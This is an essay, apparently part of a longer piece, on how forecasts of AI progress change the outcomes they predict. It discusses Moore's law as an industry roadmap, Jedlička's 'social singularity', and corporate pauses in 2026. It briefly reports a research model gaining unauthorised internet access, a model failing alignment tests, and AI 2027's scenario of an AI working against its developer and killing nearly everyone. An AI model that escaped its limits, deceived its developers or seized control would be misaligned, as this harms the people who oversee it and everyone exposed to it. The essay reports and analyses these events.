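| 10 years | 8 years | 4 years | 3 years |

A forecast of six years comes true with investment or caution, but no public forecast can come true with the ban. Any forecast under five years leads to a wait of 20 years, and any other forecast leads to a wait of three. A forecaster who told nobody could still correctly predict the three-year wait. The theorem doesn't apply to the ban because Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the reaction changes continuously, and here it jumps at five years. Harel argues that their assumptions fail in many real cases.

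People also have to believe a forecast before they react to it. Good's 1965 prediction probably changed very little for decades, because hardly anyone outside a small circle took it seriously. Forecasts from companies building the systems, and from researchers as well known as Hinton and Bengio, are harder to ignore.

### Moore's law as a plan

In the 1990s the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise about technology can turn into an obligation. Once others accept a promise that a technology will reach a certain level and plan around it, anything less counts as falling behind. Even engineers who doubt the promise may work towards the target, because they expect their rivals to. Sociologists now call the study of such effects the sociology of expectations.

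Moore's law is an unusually well-documented case. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows that the law changed several times. In 1965 Moore drew a graph with five points and predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year for at least ten years. He reasoned that adding components to a chip made each component cheaper until defects in the silicon spoiled too many chips, and that manufacturers were getting better at avoiding defects. He expected chips with 65,000 components by 1975.

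In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time in his law to about two years, for a reason that turned out to be wrong. He expected a new type of memory chip to pack components so tightly that clever design could add little more, which would slow progress by 1980. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and progress slowed almost at once. Later writers often gave the doubling time as eighteen months. By the early 1980s people also applied the law mainly to memory chips, which held more transistors than processors did. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, and that it seems so accurate partly because people kept revising it.

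The industry also worked hard to make Moore's law come true. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore used it to promote innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel, which he co-founded, relied on other firms for materials and manufacturing equipment, so it couldn't keep to the schedule alone. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped set up national and international roadmaps for chip technology.

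IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that a shared target was useful because the firms depended on one another but couldn't see all of one another's plans. For example, a company that makes equipment for printing circuits has to decide years ahead how fine the lines should be. If chip makers then want finer lines, nobody will buy the equipment, and if they are content with coarser ones, the company has spent too much. A roadmap let every firm invest on the assumption that the others would be ready at the same time. Moore later said that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

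The steady curve that Vinge relied on was therefore partly the result of a plan, which chip makers kept to by doing ever more research. Nordmann uses this against people who extend the curve indefinitely, since the manufacturers themselves expected to reach physical limits. But planning can't explain everything. Moore's forecast for 1975 came true before the industry had a common roadmap, and processor clock speeds have risen very little since the mid-2000s, although the same companies would gladly have sold faster chips. Moore's law also doesn't quite fit Merton's definition, because the belief wasn't false at the start. The shared expectation probably helped firms exploit what physics allowed, and do so on schedule.

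### A break before the breakthrough

Forecasts can also provoke people to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that writers on the risks of AI usually leave out such reactions and are therefore technological determinists. However, he mainly criticizes scenarios of gradual change. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. In another, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI does more of the work. Jedlička objects that in both scenarios feedback only makes matters worse and the public remains passive.

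A story of slow decline can be just as deterministic as a prediction of a sudden explosion. Jedlička suggests that *AI 2027*, despite its very fast takeoff, may be closer to reality in one respect, because it includes conflict between the United States and China. His criticism does apply to Ishizaki and Sugiyama's formal model of recursive self-improvement, which assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

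Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of AI. People act on their interpretation of events, so if voters blame AI for layoffs, the political effect may be the same whether or not AI caused them. Such interpretations can lead to organised action, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. People whose jobs depend on AI might also organise to defend it.

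Another of Jedlička's mechanisms is lock-in, in which early choices become hard to reverse. Britain settled its dispute over railway gauges with an Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to establish a standard. For AI, he points to early decisions about training data, safety rules and whether to publish a model's weights. He also expects AI to spread unevenly, because Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. Finally, people who feel that a machine threatens their freedom may fight to regain that freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Others may grow fond of the machine. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak.

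These mechanisms work at very different speeds, which matters for a forecast of the next two years. Children who grow up with robots won't influence policy by 2028, and Europe's different institutions won't slow a California company much if it uses its AI only for its own research. A government order or an investor panic could have an effect within weeks. A sudden explosion would therefore leave less time for most of Jedlička's mechanisms than gradual disempowerment would. But people can start reacting before the explosion begins, because they have already read the forecasts.

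Jedlička calls the most extreme form of this reaction a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. This break may come before the technology or prevent it altogether. The reaction has to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and delays alone don't qualify. It would resemble the ban in the table, where governments suddenly change what they do once a forecast falls below a certain number of years.

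He doesn't say how much redirection would count, though, and he allows that a social singularity could speed AI up, slow it down or stop it. He also thinks its timing is hard to predict. Almost any future would therefore fit the idea, which makes it a poor forecast. It is still a useful reminder that a model of AI progress can fail because its readers responded to it.

### Money and restraint in 2026

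Expectations of an intelligence explosion have probably helped to bring one closer. Fisher and Severini point out that people who believe in an explosion have a strong reason to get there first. Fear can motivate people just as hope does. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The next year he helped found OpenAI, which became a leading company in the race. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it aimed to have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Investors, suppliers and rivals can prepare for such a target, as they can for a date on the chip industry's roadmap.

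The size of the effect is unclear. Investors who expected only good software sales would also have paid for many data centres. Historians of Moore's law can point to roadmaps that firms agreed on, but nobody has separated the money companies raised because of the explosion forecast from the money they would have raised anyway.

OpenAI also showed restraint in 2026, though forecasts weren't always the reason. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In a November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said it had done so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning in August. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards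 in alignment tests.

The September pause and the shelved model were responses to things that had already happened. A company that thought superintelligence was impossible would still want to stop a program that got onto the internet when it shouldn't have. But older forecasts had some influence. Researchers began to worry about deceptive AI long before any system was capable of much deception, and without those worries, OpenAI might not have run the tests that its model failed.

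The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, relied much more directly on a forecast. On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. His office says Britain will seek such an agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The autumn's incidents may have made other governments more willing to listen. So far the proposal hasn't slowed anyone's research.

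Calls for restraint have also met resistance. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect colluded illegally by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. If the suit made companies afraid to talk to each other, warnings meant to slow AI down would have made a joint slowdown harder.

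All this falls well short of a social singularity. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the August one affected only part of its training. Its rivals were free to continue, and OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model in November.

### Two endings

Many forecasters say they never claimed the future was fixed, and that they publish scenarios partly so people can avoid them. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has two endings, which split in the autumn of 2027 when the leading American company finds evidence that its best AI system is working against it. In one, the company carries on because China is close behind, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, returns to systems that people can monitor more easily and keeps later ones under control, though a small group ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* invited readers to challenge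 the scenario and write alternatives.

This is a good answer to the charge of treating people as onlookers, since a single decision determines whether humanity survives. It is less convincing about the explosion itself. Both endings lead to superintelligence, the slowdown lasts only months, and people don't decide against building superintelligence in either ending. The forecast of November 2026 leaves more room for choice, because it expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if companies don't deliberately slow down a lot.

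A condition like that can become an excuse. Popper complained that Marx's followers kept inventing new explanations when his predictions failed, and a forecaster whose date passes could say that the warning had worked. To prevent this, forecasters could state in advance how much delay a slowdown would explain, depending on its length and the number of companies involved. If every leading company stopped for 18 months, a forecast for 2027 could fairly move to 2029. But the 25 days at OpenAI won't explain the lack of such an AI researcher at the end of 2028.
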